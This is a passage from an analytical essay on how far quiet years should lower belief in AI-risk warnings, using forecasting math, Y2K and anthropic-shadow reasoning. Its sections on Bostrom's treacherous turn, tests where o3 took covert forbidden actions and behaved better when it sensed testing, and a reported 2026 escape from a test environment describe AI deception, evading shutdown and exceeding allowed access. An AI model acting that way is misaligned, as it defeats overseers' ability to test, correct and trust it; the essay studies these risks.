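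The evidence counts against the warnings, but how much depends on what probability the Forum meant by "may". Suppose a critic had given AI fakes a 5% chance of visibly disrupting a major election in 2024. If the Forum meant 20%, the quiet outcome lowers a reader's belief in its warning from 50% to 46%. If it meant 50%, belief falls to 34%. A writer who predicts Armageddon presumably means something like 90%, and belief in that forecast falls to about 10%. These figures assume that observers would have noticed the disruption, which is reasonable for chaos at the polls but doubtful for small shifts in opinion.

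The 2025 elections also fell within the Forum's two years. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research center, has described attempts that year to use AI to reduce turnout, along with more sophisticated disinformation. The failure of the boldest predictions for 2024 therefore doesn't show that later elections will be safe.

### A forecast that failed and two warnings that came true

The laboratory trial also tested some forecasts. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had estimated that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without it. They were forecasting ability, not harm, but unlike most warnings, their forecast had a number and a deadline.

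The forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong. If each of the 77 participants had had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer would succeed in only about one trial in a million. The researchers were even further off, having assumed when they planned the trial that 40% of this group would succeed. But the experts also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's range of uncertainty. The trial therefore refutes the belief that many novices would succeed, without ruling out that AI could roughly double their chances.

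The Turing Institute gave a warning that came true. In May 2024, before the British general election, it warned that AI could contribute to a "degraded and polarised information space" and to online harassment through deepfakes, as TechInformed reported. It gave no probability. The institute also said that AI had had a limited effect on specific election results, and that it had found interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023.

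The harassment that the institute warned about did happen. Stockwell describes sexual deepfakes of female British politicians, many of whom said the clips had distressed them, and he fears that more such cases would discourage women from standing. The institute deserves only a little credit for this warning, because few people who doubted that deepfakes would swing the election also doubted that somebody would use them for abuse.

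Amodei's warning about cybersecurity was more impressive. He testified that he was concerned people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" in that field, as well as in biology, within two to three years. By April 2026, three months before the three years were up, Claude Mythos had shown how well AI could find and exploit flaws in software. The ability arrived on time, although the cyber incidents of 2026 caused only limited damage. Amodei had an advantage over most forecasters because his company was building the systems whose progress he was predicting.

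### How many warnings it takes to check a forecaster

"Substantial risk" has no agreed numerical meaning. If Amodei meant 20%, his claim would not have been proved wrong even if the ability had clearly not arrived by July 2026, because events correctly given a 20% chance don't happen four times out of five. Someone who uses the phrase is therefore very hard to prove wrong. A critic can reasonably reply that someone who always speaks of substantial risks and is always excused afterward has told the public very little.

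Settling this requires checking many claims together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If none of the predicted events happen, the number of claims needed to show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated depends on the probability they gave. The following table uses the same 5% cut-off as the rule of three.

| Probability given each time | Claims in a row that must come to nothing |
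|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. If someone repeatedly gives a 20% chance to events whose true chance is 10%, some of them will still happen. It would take roughly 80 such claims to have an 80% chance of catching the error by the same standard.

These numbers also hold only if the claims are independent, and warnings about AI seldom are. Amodei's concerns about biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and computer security all rested on the same forecast of rapid progress. If progress had stalled, all four would have failed together, and a reader should have counted that as little more than one failure. Hardly anybody has published 14 independent warnings with probabilities and deadlines that have passed, let alone 80. Pooling many people's warnings would produce a larger sample, but it would measure the group's accuracy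 and reveal little about any one member's.

The cases above are too few and too different for such a check, so each has to stand on its own.

| Warning | Horizon closed | Condition | Probability | What happened | Effect on a reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI able to supply all the missing expertise for biological weapons | July 2026 | Guardrails missing | "Substantial risk" | Little measured help for novices in 2025; Anthropic later reported significant help for well-resourced groups | Down for novices, slightly up for skilled groups |
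| Amodei: large-scale misuse of AI in cybersecurity | July 2026 | None stated | "Could" | The ability arrived; damage was limited | Up for the ability, slightly down for the harm |
| World Economic Forum: false information, magnified by AI, disrupts elections | January 2026 | None stated | "May" | No conclusive evidence that AI fakes affected a result in 2024 | Down, by more if "may" meant "probably" |
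| Trial forecasters: novices with AI complete the core tasks | August 2025 | None stated | 27% of participants | 5.2% did | Sharply down |
| Turing Institute: deepfake harassment around the British election | July 2024 | None stated | "Could" | It happened | Slightly up |

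## Warnings about systems not yet built

Few of the gravest warnings could appear in that table, because they apply only to systems that nobody has built. Years without such systems don't test whether they would be dangerous, but they do test any forecast of when they would arrive. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge due to open in 2024 will collapse under heavy traffic, and it is still unfinished in 2026. The engineer was wrong about the opening date, but the delay isn't evidence about whether the bridge would collapse.

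The same holds when forecasters attach probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within five years and a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe once it exists. Another agrees about the danger but gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by then. If five years pass without AGI, a reader who began with equal confidence in the two timetables should now give the first only a 20% chance of being right. The 25% estimate shouldn't change, because there has been no AGI to test it. But the chance of a catastrophe by any fixed date falls, since a later arrival leaves less time for one.

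### Counting years and counting exposure

Danger may also rise gradually as systems improve, in which case the early years would be weaker tests of the warnings than the later ones. Two hypotheses about the seven years since OpenAI published GPT-2 illustrate the difference. In the first, the hazard rate was 10% every year. In the second, it started at about 0.16% and doubled every year, reaching 10% only in the seventh. The table shows how seven years without catastrophe would change the beliefs of a reader who starts at even odds between each hypothesis and no risk.

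| | Constant hazard | Doubling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seven uneventful years | 48% | 81% |
| Belief after seven uneventful years | 32% | 45% |
| Hazard in the eighth year | 10% | 20% |
| Belief after ten uneventful years | 26% | 7% |

Seven uneventful years barely weaken the doubling hypothesis, although it predicts much greater future danger than the constant-hazard hypothesis and puts the hazard at 80% in the tenth year. But because its predicted hazard rises so steeply, three more uneventful years would make it the less credible of the two.

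The difference also appears when we count exposure to capable systems instead of years. If the first year brings one unit of exposure and each later year brings twice as much as the one before, the first seven years bring 127 units and the eighth alone brings 128. By the 5% standard used earlier, seven uneventful years rule out a yearly hazard above 35% if every year counts the same, but only a hazard above about 95% for the eighth year if exposure doubles annually.

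The doubling here is invented. Researchers can measure how capable AI systems are, but nobody has measured how the chance of a catastrophe depends on capability, and better safeguards could make that chance fall. People who believe the hazard is rising should therefore say in advance how steeply it rises. Otherwise they can explain away any number of years without a catastrophe by saying that the steep rise hasn't started yet.

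### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a danger that is harder to test, because a dangerous AI may behave well at first. He imagines an AI that aims to please its sponsor and realizes that the best way is to turn the sponsor into a "grinning idiot". The AI may hide this idea while people can still stop it, and act on it once they can't.

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the point at which an AI that cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to act against its makers, and does. A weak AI that wants something its makers would forbid has a good reason to cooperate, since they could shut it down or retrain it. A cleverer AI would see this sooner and cooperate more convincingly. On this view, years of helpful behavior from weak systems provide little evidence of how a strong one will behave.

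He also anticipated the argument from uneventful years. In his story, AI takes over more and more work, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgment, engineers install smarter software, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Meanwhile, alarmists keep predicting intolerable harm and keep being wrong. When a developer finally tests a truly powerful system and it behaves well, hardly anyone listens to the remaining critics, and the developer releases it.

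The alarmists in this story were wrong about trucks and drones, and the public was right to trust those machines more as their record improved. The mistake was to extend that trust to a system with a motive to deceive its testers. The story shows how a good record could mislead people, but it gives no reason to think that our own record is misleading, because a world in which AI stays safe would have the same trucks, drones and discredited alarmists.

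### No agreed alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky gave another reason why people might stay calm until very late. He argued that no event will persuade everyone at once that AGI is near. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he explains that smoke under a door is a surer sign of fire than a ringing alarm. People still leave when the alarm sounds, because they know nobody will think them foolish for leaving. He cites an experiment in which students sat in a room with signs of a fire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those with others were much less likely to respond.

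He added that five years before an important technology appears, it often still seems decades away, even to scientists in the field. A MetaFilter user, zabuni, objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than zabuni had been alive. Both can be right, which suggests that experts' sense of how far off AGI is deserves little trust, whether it seems close or distant to them.

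Later events fit Yudkowsky's claim about alarms. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signals, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI systems have since managed all of them, and most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. But perhaps these were poor signals and people were right to ignore them. If there is no reliable alarm, not hearing one doesn't show whether AGI is near or far away.

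### Can anyone test such a theory?

Critics have a serious objection to a theory that predicts calm until disaster. Until the disaster, it makes exactly the same predictions as the theory that AI is safe. No period of good behavior could reassure its believers, so the precautions it calls for would never end. Someone could similarly claim that a vaccine is harmless for fifty years and then kills everyone who took it, and the vaccine's record so far wouldn't refute that either. Religious believers who say that God has unknown reasons for every apparent evil protect their belief in the same way, but they also give up learning God's intentions from what happens in the world.

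On June 6, 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* through Andreessen Horowitz. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that the manifesto ran to nearly 7,000 words and was meant to persuade people to stop "freaking out" about AI. Andreessen asked of warnings about AI catastrophe, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the main answer he got was "You can't prove it won't happen!" and called the position behind these warnings a conspiracy theory about math and code.

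One reply is that a danger can be real even if nobody can test for it beforehand. Burton, in *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, answered a later Andreessen essay with the philosophers' old example of a turkey that takes each day's feeding as further proof that it is safe, until it is slaughtered. A family dog is also fed every day, but it is right to feel safe. The two animals differ in why people feed them, and counting meals doesn't reveal the reason. Similarly, judging whether an AI system is safe requires studying how training shapes what it will try to do.

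Andreessen's own thesis, that "AI will save the world", has the same fault, since he gives no date for it and no way to test it. Pointing this out embarrasses him but doesn't answer his questions.

A better reply is that most versions of the fear do predict something observable before the disaster. A treacherous turn requires an AI that has goals its makers didn't intend, knows that they would object, can hide those goals and can win if it acts. These conditions need not all appear at the same time. An AI that wanted to deceive people but was bad at it would leave traces, such as lies that testers catch or clumsy attempts to avoid a shutdown. Anyone who expects such traces should worry less if researchers look hard for years and find none. Andreessen's complaint does hold against people who think that AI will go from no deception to perfect deception in one step, because nothing that happens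 before the disaster could refute them.

### What well-behaved chatbots show

People have watched chatbots more closely than any other AI systems, and both sides cite them as evidence. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) recalls Bostrom's examples of an AI that counts the grains of sand on an island or makes as many paperclips as it can, and says he "lets his speculative imagination run wild". Chatbots, by contrast, usually understand what people mean by a request and what most people would consider wrong. Shapiro and El Louadi both treated the record up to 2025 as evidence in AI's favor. An early *Review of SuperIntelligence* had already disputed Bostrom's view that ethical behavior is especially hard to build into a machine. Critics argue that if it were, the first machines able to discuss ethics would have been very bad at behaving decently.

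Defenders answer that Bostrom never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. The AI in his example may know that its sponsor wouldn't want to become a grinning idiot, but its goal is something else. A chatbot's grasp of morality therefore doesn't show what it would do with real power, and a system that only answers questions has had little chance to seize any.

Test results so far partly support each side. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that a new kind of training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert, forbidden actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. This suggests that developers can correct bad behavior once they find it. But the models often recognized that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. El Louadi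 also wrote before July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment.

The good behavior of AI systems so far is strong evidence against the fear that AI would follow ordinary instructions with disastrous literalness, because that problem should have appeared in systems like these. It is weaker evidence against the fear that training produces motives nobody intended. On that question, the early chatbots provide the most reliable evidence because they were too limited to keep up a pretense, but they are also the least like the systems people fear. As models improve, their behavior becomes more relevant but harder to take at face value, since they may be able to keep up a pretense.

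### Observations named in advance

Just before Andreessen asked his questions, 22 people had spent eight weeks working on answers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Everyone estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

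Discussion alone changed the estimates little. The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to the risk after GPT-4.

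The best question for narrowing the gap between worried and skeptical participants was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. A worried participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael put the chance of existential catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a "yes" at 31.5%. Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% after a "yes" and fall to 19.4% after a "no". The estimate of a skeptic called Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way.

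So at least some worried people can say what would reassure them and by how much, though the amount is small. The two began 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect to be 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer. To reassure Yael, somebody competent would have to look for the dangerous abilities and not find them, which is a more specific condition than a decade without catastrophe.

Some other events would change people's minds far more, but the participants thought most of them unlikely. The table gives median answers.

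| Event by 2030 | Who would change their mind | Chance they gave the event | Estimate of existential catastrophe before | Estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills large numbers of people twice, more the second time | Skeptics | 0.25% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | Skeptics | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Worried group | 5% | 25% | 2% |
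| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | Worried group | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Worried group | 11.5% | 25% | 40% |

By contrast, US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 would not change the median member's estimate of extinction risk in either group. The missing growth that Hanania asks about may be good evidence about AI's economic effects, but neither group treated it as evidence about extinction.

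Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. The median worried participant said AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. An uneventful decade can count against the 2045 forecast, but it can't show that the skeptics are right about later centuries.

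One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so people who fail to persuade a group chosen for its good forecasting record should doubt their own argument. Another reader suggested that people worried about AI need long arguments because they predict a break with history, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. That explains why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

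To find more informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. They asked which plausible events would most change the interviewees' estimates of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their own estimates of that chance.

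The researchers scored a subset of the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing humanity's fate. The new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The question that scored highest, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

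These scores are rough because they come from only eight people making quick guesses about tiny probabilities. But the questions are public, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative ones.

Scores on AI tests are easier to collect but distinguish less well between competing views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. The actual scores are therefore some evidence about who is right. However, someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong things can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for human-level AI.

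### *AI 2027* and its postponed dates

The scenario *AI 2027*, which El Louadi examined, was published on April 3, 2025. It gives dates for the steps that lead up to the danger, so readers can check it before any disaster is due. According to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025), the scenario's leading company has a fully self-improving AI by June 2027.

*AI 2027* never presented that date as certain. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, saw roughly a 50% chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder, an earlier step in the story. The scenario also has two endings, and only one leads toward an AI takeover. If 2027 ends uneventfully, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about a sequence of events its writers considered plausible, which is a smaller mistake than the title suggests.

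In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland concluded that the progress they could measure in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario allowed 26 months from publication to self-improving AI. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 26 months become 40, and the date moves from June 2027 to August 2028. At 75%, it moves to about the end of February 2028. Both dates assume that the rest of the scenario slips in proportion, which is doubtful because the scenario describes accelerating progress.

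The overall grade also combines very different results. AI companies' revenue ran ahead of the scenario, according to a reply by one of the graders on the blog Second Thoughts. The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research scored very badly, mostly because the authors had overestimated the starting point. After they published the scenario, a METR study suggested that AI tools were helping programmers much less than they had thought. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. Readers may be wary of that argument because the authors were grading their own work, but they had published the low grade before they made it.

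The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. During 2025, it came to expect the main milestones later than it had in April. By January 2026, so many people had misunderstood the changes that the project published a post to clarify them. In spring 2026, it moved its estimates earlier again.

### Telling honest revision from a moving deadline

A forecaster who keeps pushing back a predicted date may still be honest. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The midpoint of that forecast is five years away. If two years pass without AGI, the midpoint moves to year six, so the date slips by a year even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Someone who gives AGI a constant 10% chance each year will always put the midpoint about six and a half years away. They can repeat that forecast indefinitely without contradiction,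 but it becomes less credible with each year that passes without AGI.

Since honest forecasts can slip too, a reader has to look at how the forecaster handles the change. Four questions help:

1. Did the forecaster say beforehand what should happen along the way, and what would change their mind?
2. Did new evidence prompt the revision, and would opposite evidence have moved the date earlier?
3. Does the forecaster count the old date as a miss and leave it where others can find it?
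4. Does the new forecast give up anything, such as a lower chance of arrival in the next few years?

*AI 2027* does well on this test. It made detailed predictions for 2025, a published self-assessment gave them a disappointing grade, and its dates have been revised in both directions. The revisions to later dates also lowered the probability of an early arrival. But the grade measures only the speed of progress. *AI 2027* could get every date right and still be wrong that the resulting AI would be dangerous, and slow progress wouldn't show that the AI would be safe.

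Outsiders can apply the same discipline to other people's forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 gave readers less to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. The author gave the company some credit for naming a date, but wished it had defined the prediction more precisely and said what should happen before then. Without such milestones, Anthropic could keep its date until the last month and then announce a new one, and readers would have had no earlier chance to see that the prediction was failing.

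## Precaution and survival as explanations of a quiet record

A danger can be real even if the harm has not occurred. People may have prevented it, or, if the harm was extinction, nobody would be left to record the cases in which it occurred. Defenders of AI warnings can use either explanation, but either can also become an excuse because it can account for any number of uneventful years.

### The year-2000 problem

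A self-defeating warning leads people to prevent the harm it describes. The usual example is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. To save scarce memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. In the late 1990s, many people predicted severe economic damage when the date changed, and some expected the end of the world as they knew it. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion on repairs. When the day came, the most serious failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005).

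Officials credited the repairs with preventing a Y2K crisis. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted" and judged the estimated $100 billion spent in the United States necessary. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had said before 2000 that the problem was exaggerated, concluded that most of the money was wasted.

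A quiet New Year in the United States could not settle this, because both sides expected one. Suppose the alarmed view was that an unprepared country had a 60% chance of serious disruption and that repairs cut the chance to 5%, while the skeptical view was that there was no danger either way. If a reader started out giving each view a 50% chance, a quiet New Year would lower their belief in the alarmed view to 49% in a country that made the repairs and to 29% in a country that did not.

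Several countries came close to providing that test. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and people in Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. In September 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. These predictions failed. Italy and Eastern Europe had hardly any trouble, and small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare reopened with few or no problems.

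The Senate committee offered several explanations afterward. It had known little about how far other countries relied on computers. Some countries had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than it realized, or had set their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign sites, and extra staff had stood by to run systems by hand. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies had sent patches worldwide, which protected people who never prepared.

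Italy was therefore not a perfect comparison, but Quiggin has good replies. The original warnings described a fault hidden in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one, and borrowed know-how could not have replaced those checks. If latecomers could get by while spending so little, Australia could have done the same.

Countries may also have hidden some failures. On an official website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that people abroad were embarrassed to admit their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. A country could hide a faulty payroll program, but it could hardly hide a national blackout.

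Engineers did find real faults, however, and Martyn Thomas describes several in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He had led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, so he had as much of a stake in the verdict as Quiggin. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to December 31, 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks stopped, so the company could not have paid its workers. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date faults in about three. The forum post *Y2K*, which presents the repairs as a model for AI alignment, stresses that testing caught such faults in time.

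The clearest success involved a related leap-year fault. On December 31, 1996, it shut down an aluminum plant and damaged the equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to override the system by hand. The damage at the first plant, which had no warning, shows what the override prevented.

The repairs prevented some failures, as Quiggin accepts, but there is little evidence that they prevented a general collapse. By late 1999, the Senate committee had seen tests suggesting that 0.001% of the chips built into equipment would fail, rather than the 2% to 3% projected earlier. An error that large means much of the danger never existed.

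Quiggin also explains why few officials questioned the program. An official who proposed fixing faults as they appeared would gain little if this worked and risked blame if an important system failed, while one who recommended checking everything could always attribute a quiet New Year to the checks.

### Precautions against AI misuse

AI companies have the same incentive to credit their safeguards, so they should have to provide similar evidence. They could compare people who took a precaution with people who did not, or identify a harm that was on its way and explain how the precaution stopped it. Misuse can also leave evidence that a date fault cannot, because somebody has to attempt it and a company may be able to detect failed attempts.

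By these standards, OpenAI's caution is a poor explanation for the quiet months of GPT-2's staged release in 2019, and the model's weakness is a better one. If the delay had been preventing a large amount of fake news and spam, it should have appeared once anyone could download the full model, but by Clark's account the misuse came mostly with much better systems. OpenAI also had no blocked attacks to cite.

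The safeguards on the models of 2025 are a somewhat better explanation for the quiet record, but not where novices are concerned. In the laboratory trial of summer 2025, leading models gave novices little measurable help even with the filters switched off. The trial was small, but it suggests that filters had little to do with the absence of biological attacks by untrained people that year, because the models could not yet have helped them much.

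For the strongest models of 2026, precaution is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm, so the safeguards had something to block. But this is Anthropic's own finding. Few such groups exist, so a few months without catastrophe would be likely even without safeguards.

Anthropic's other precaution, giving selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, worked in a way that outsiders can check. The organizations used the model to find and repair flaws in their software so that attackers could not exploit them. Owners who were slow to install the repairs provide a comparison group. If attackers broke into their machines through those flaws but failed against updated ones, we could credit the early access with preventing break-ins. If nobody attacked either group, we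 would learn little about whether the early access had been necessary.

Counts of blocked requests are harder to interpret. A filter that blocks a thousand questions about pathogens may have blocked only students. To claim that it prevented an attack, a company would need to show that at least one person asking had the intent and means to carry one out and could not easily have found the answer elsewhere. Models that anyone can download and modify offer another comparison, because users can remove their safeguards. But these models are usually weaker than the best ones companies keep on their own servers, so the comparison is imperfect, just as countries with few computers were an imperfect test of Y2K.

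Sometimes a precaution fails and no catastrophe follows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The damage was limited, but the test environment does not explain why.

The AI pause proposed in a 2023 open letter never happened, so it cannot explain the absence of a catastrophe. Its supporters might argue that the letter made the world safer indirectly, by encouraging laws and safety tests, but they would then have to say which of these measures stopped a disaster, and how.

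If safeguards are the reason 2025 was harmless, the same safeguards should make 2027 safer too. A forecaster who uses them to explain the past but leaves them out of next year's estimate needs a reason to think they will stop working, such as more capable models or more determined attackers.

### The anthropic shadow

The other explanation for a quiet record is a selection effect. If AI had killed everyone in 2024, nobody would be discussing its safety record in 2026. Some people conclude that humanity's survival is not evidence of how dangerous the past was.

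*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The "shadow" covers the disasters we could not find in our past because they would have prevented our existence. In the paper's example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

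Picture 1,000 Earths under these conditions. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited Earths, and on 50 of them, or 9%, people find an eruption in their past. If they took 9% as the chance of an eruption, they would be too low by a factor of 5.5. With P for the chance of the disaster and Q for humanity's chance of surviving it, the general formula is:

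Factor of underestimation = (1 − P + P × Q) ÷ Q

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can't use the historical record to estimate the likelihood of a disaster that nobody could survive.

Applied to AI, the argument would cancel some of the evidence from uneventful years. In 2019, a reader might have given equal odds to a 10% yearly risk of extinction and to no risk. Seven years of survival had a 48% chance under the 10% risk, so by the earlier calculation they should lower the reader's belief in it from 50% to 32%. A believer in the shadow would object that anyone alive to ask the question was certain to find that humanity had survived, whichever hypothesis was true. On that view, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50%.

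Counting worlds again shows the error in this objection. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds in 2019, 500 with the 10% annual hazard and 500 with none. Seven years later, people are still alive in about 239 of the dangerous worlds and all 500 safe ones. A survivor is therefore in one of 739 worlds, 32% of which are dangerous. Conditioning on being alive gives the same answer as before, as long as we account for the dangerous worlds that were lost. We would get 50% only if we reset the two groups to equal size after the deaths.

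### Thomas's criticism

The counting argument depends on the disputed assumption that a person's own survival is ordinary evidence. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) defends that assumption in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* with a series of cases, each only slightly different from the one before.

1. Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times. He should conclude that its chance of landing heads is close to the share of heads he has seen.
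2. Jacob's dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she never does. Her silence makes heads look rarer, but Jacob has already counted the heads. Once he knows the count, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin.
3. Jill lives on Mars, which has no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth. Eruptions correspond to heads, and an eruption that ends life on Earth corresponds to a bark. She finds several eruptions, none of them fatal, and should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency she sees.
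4. Jack lives on Earth and has the same record. Jill could have discovered that the Earth was dead, and Jack could not. But they know the same facts about eruptions, and being Jack instead of Jill gives him no further information about how common eruptions are. He should reach her conclusion.

Thomas's principle is that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had different evidence. He illustrates it with a woman who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only big fish. Normally she learns nothing about small fish from this catch, because they would have slipped through. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is good evidence that there are no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine what she should believe.

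The step from the dog to Mars is the most open to challenge. Unlike a coin flip, a fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world make that number relevant. Thomas expects disagreement here and replies that our everyday reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on how many people the future will contain.

He also explains why the factor of 5.5 is wrong. Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 periods of a million years, or one in eleven. The record seems misleading because survivors would expect to find this same frequency if the true chance were 50%. But if the chance were 50%, humanity would have had only about a two-in-a-million chance of surviving all 22 periods, compared with about 15% if it were one in eleven. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.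 Considering only one of them is base-rate neglect, the same mistake as trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

A rival approach can give a similar result. The post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who exist. In its example, humanity had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War under one hypothesis and a 90% chance under another. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the more dangerous one a probability of 1.1%.

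The shadow argument applies especially poorly to AI. Thomas contrasts two researchers. One seeks out people aged 100 and finds that none has died of a heart attack. The other picks young people at random and sees them all reach 100. Only the second has learned something about the health of the people studied. Anyone alive in 2019 is in the second researcher's position, because they could have estimated the odds of surviving the next seven years before those years began.

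### Tegmark and Bostrom's attempted correction

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to measure a risk of extinction without using our own survival as evidence. They considered cosmic disasters that would permanently destroy or sterilize a planet. In their view, the Earth's long survival could not rule out that such disasters typically struck a planet every 10,000 years and that ours had been extremely lucky.

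They relied instead on the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, they reasoned, almost all civilizations would arise on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached their part of space. Ours formed fairly late, which suggests that disasters are rare. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years.

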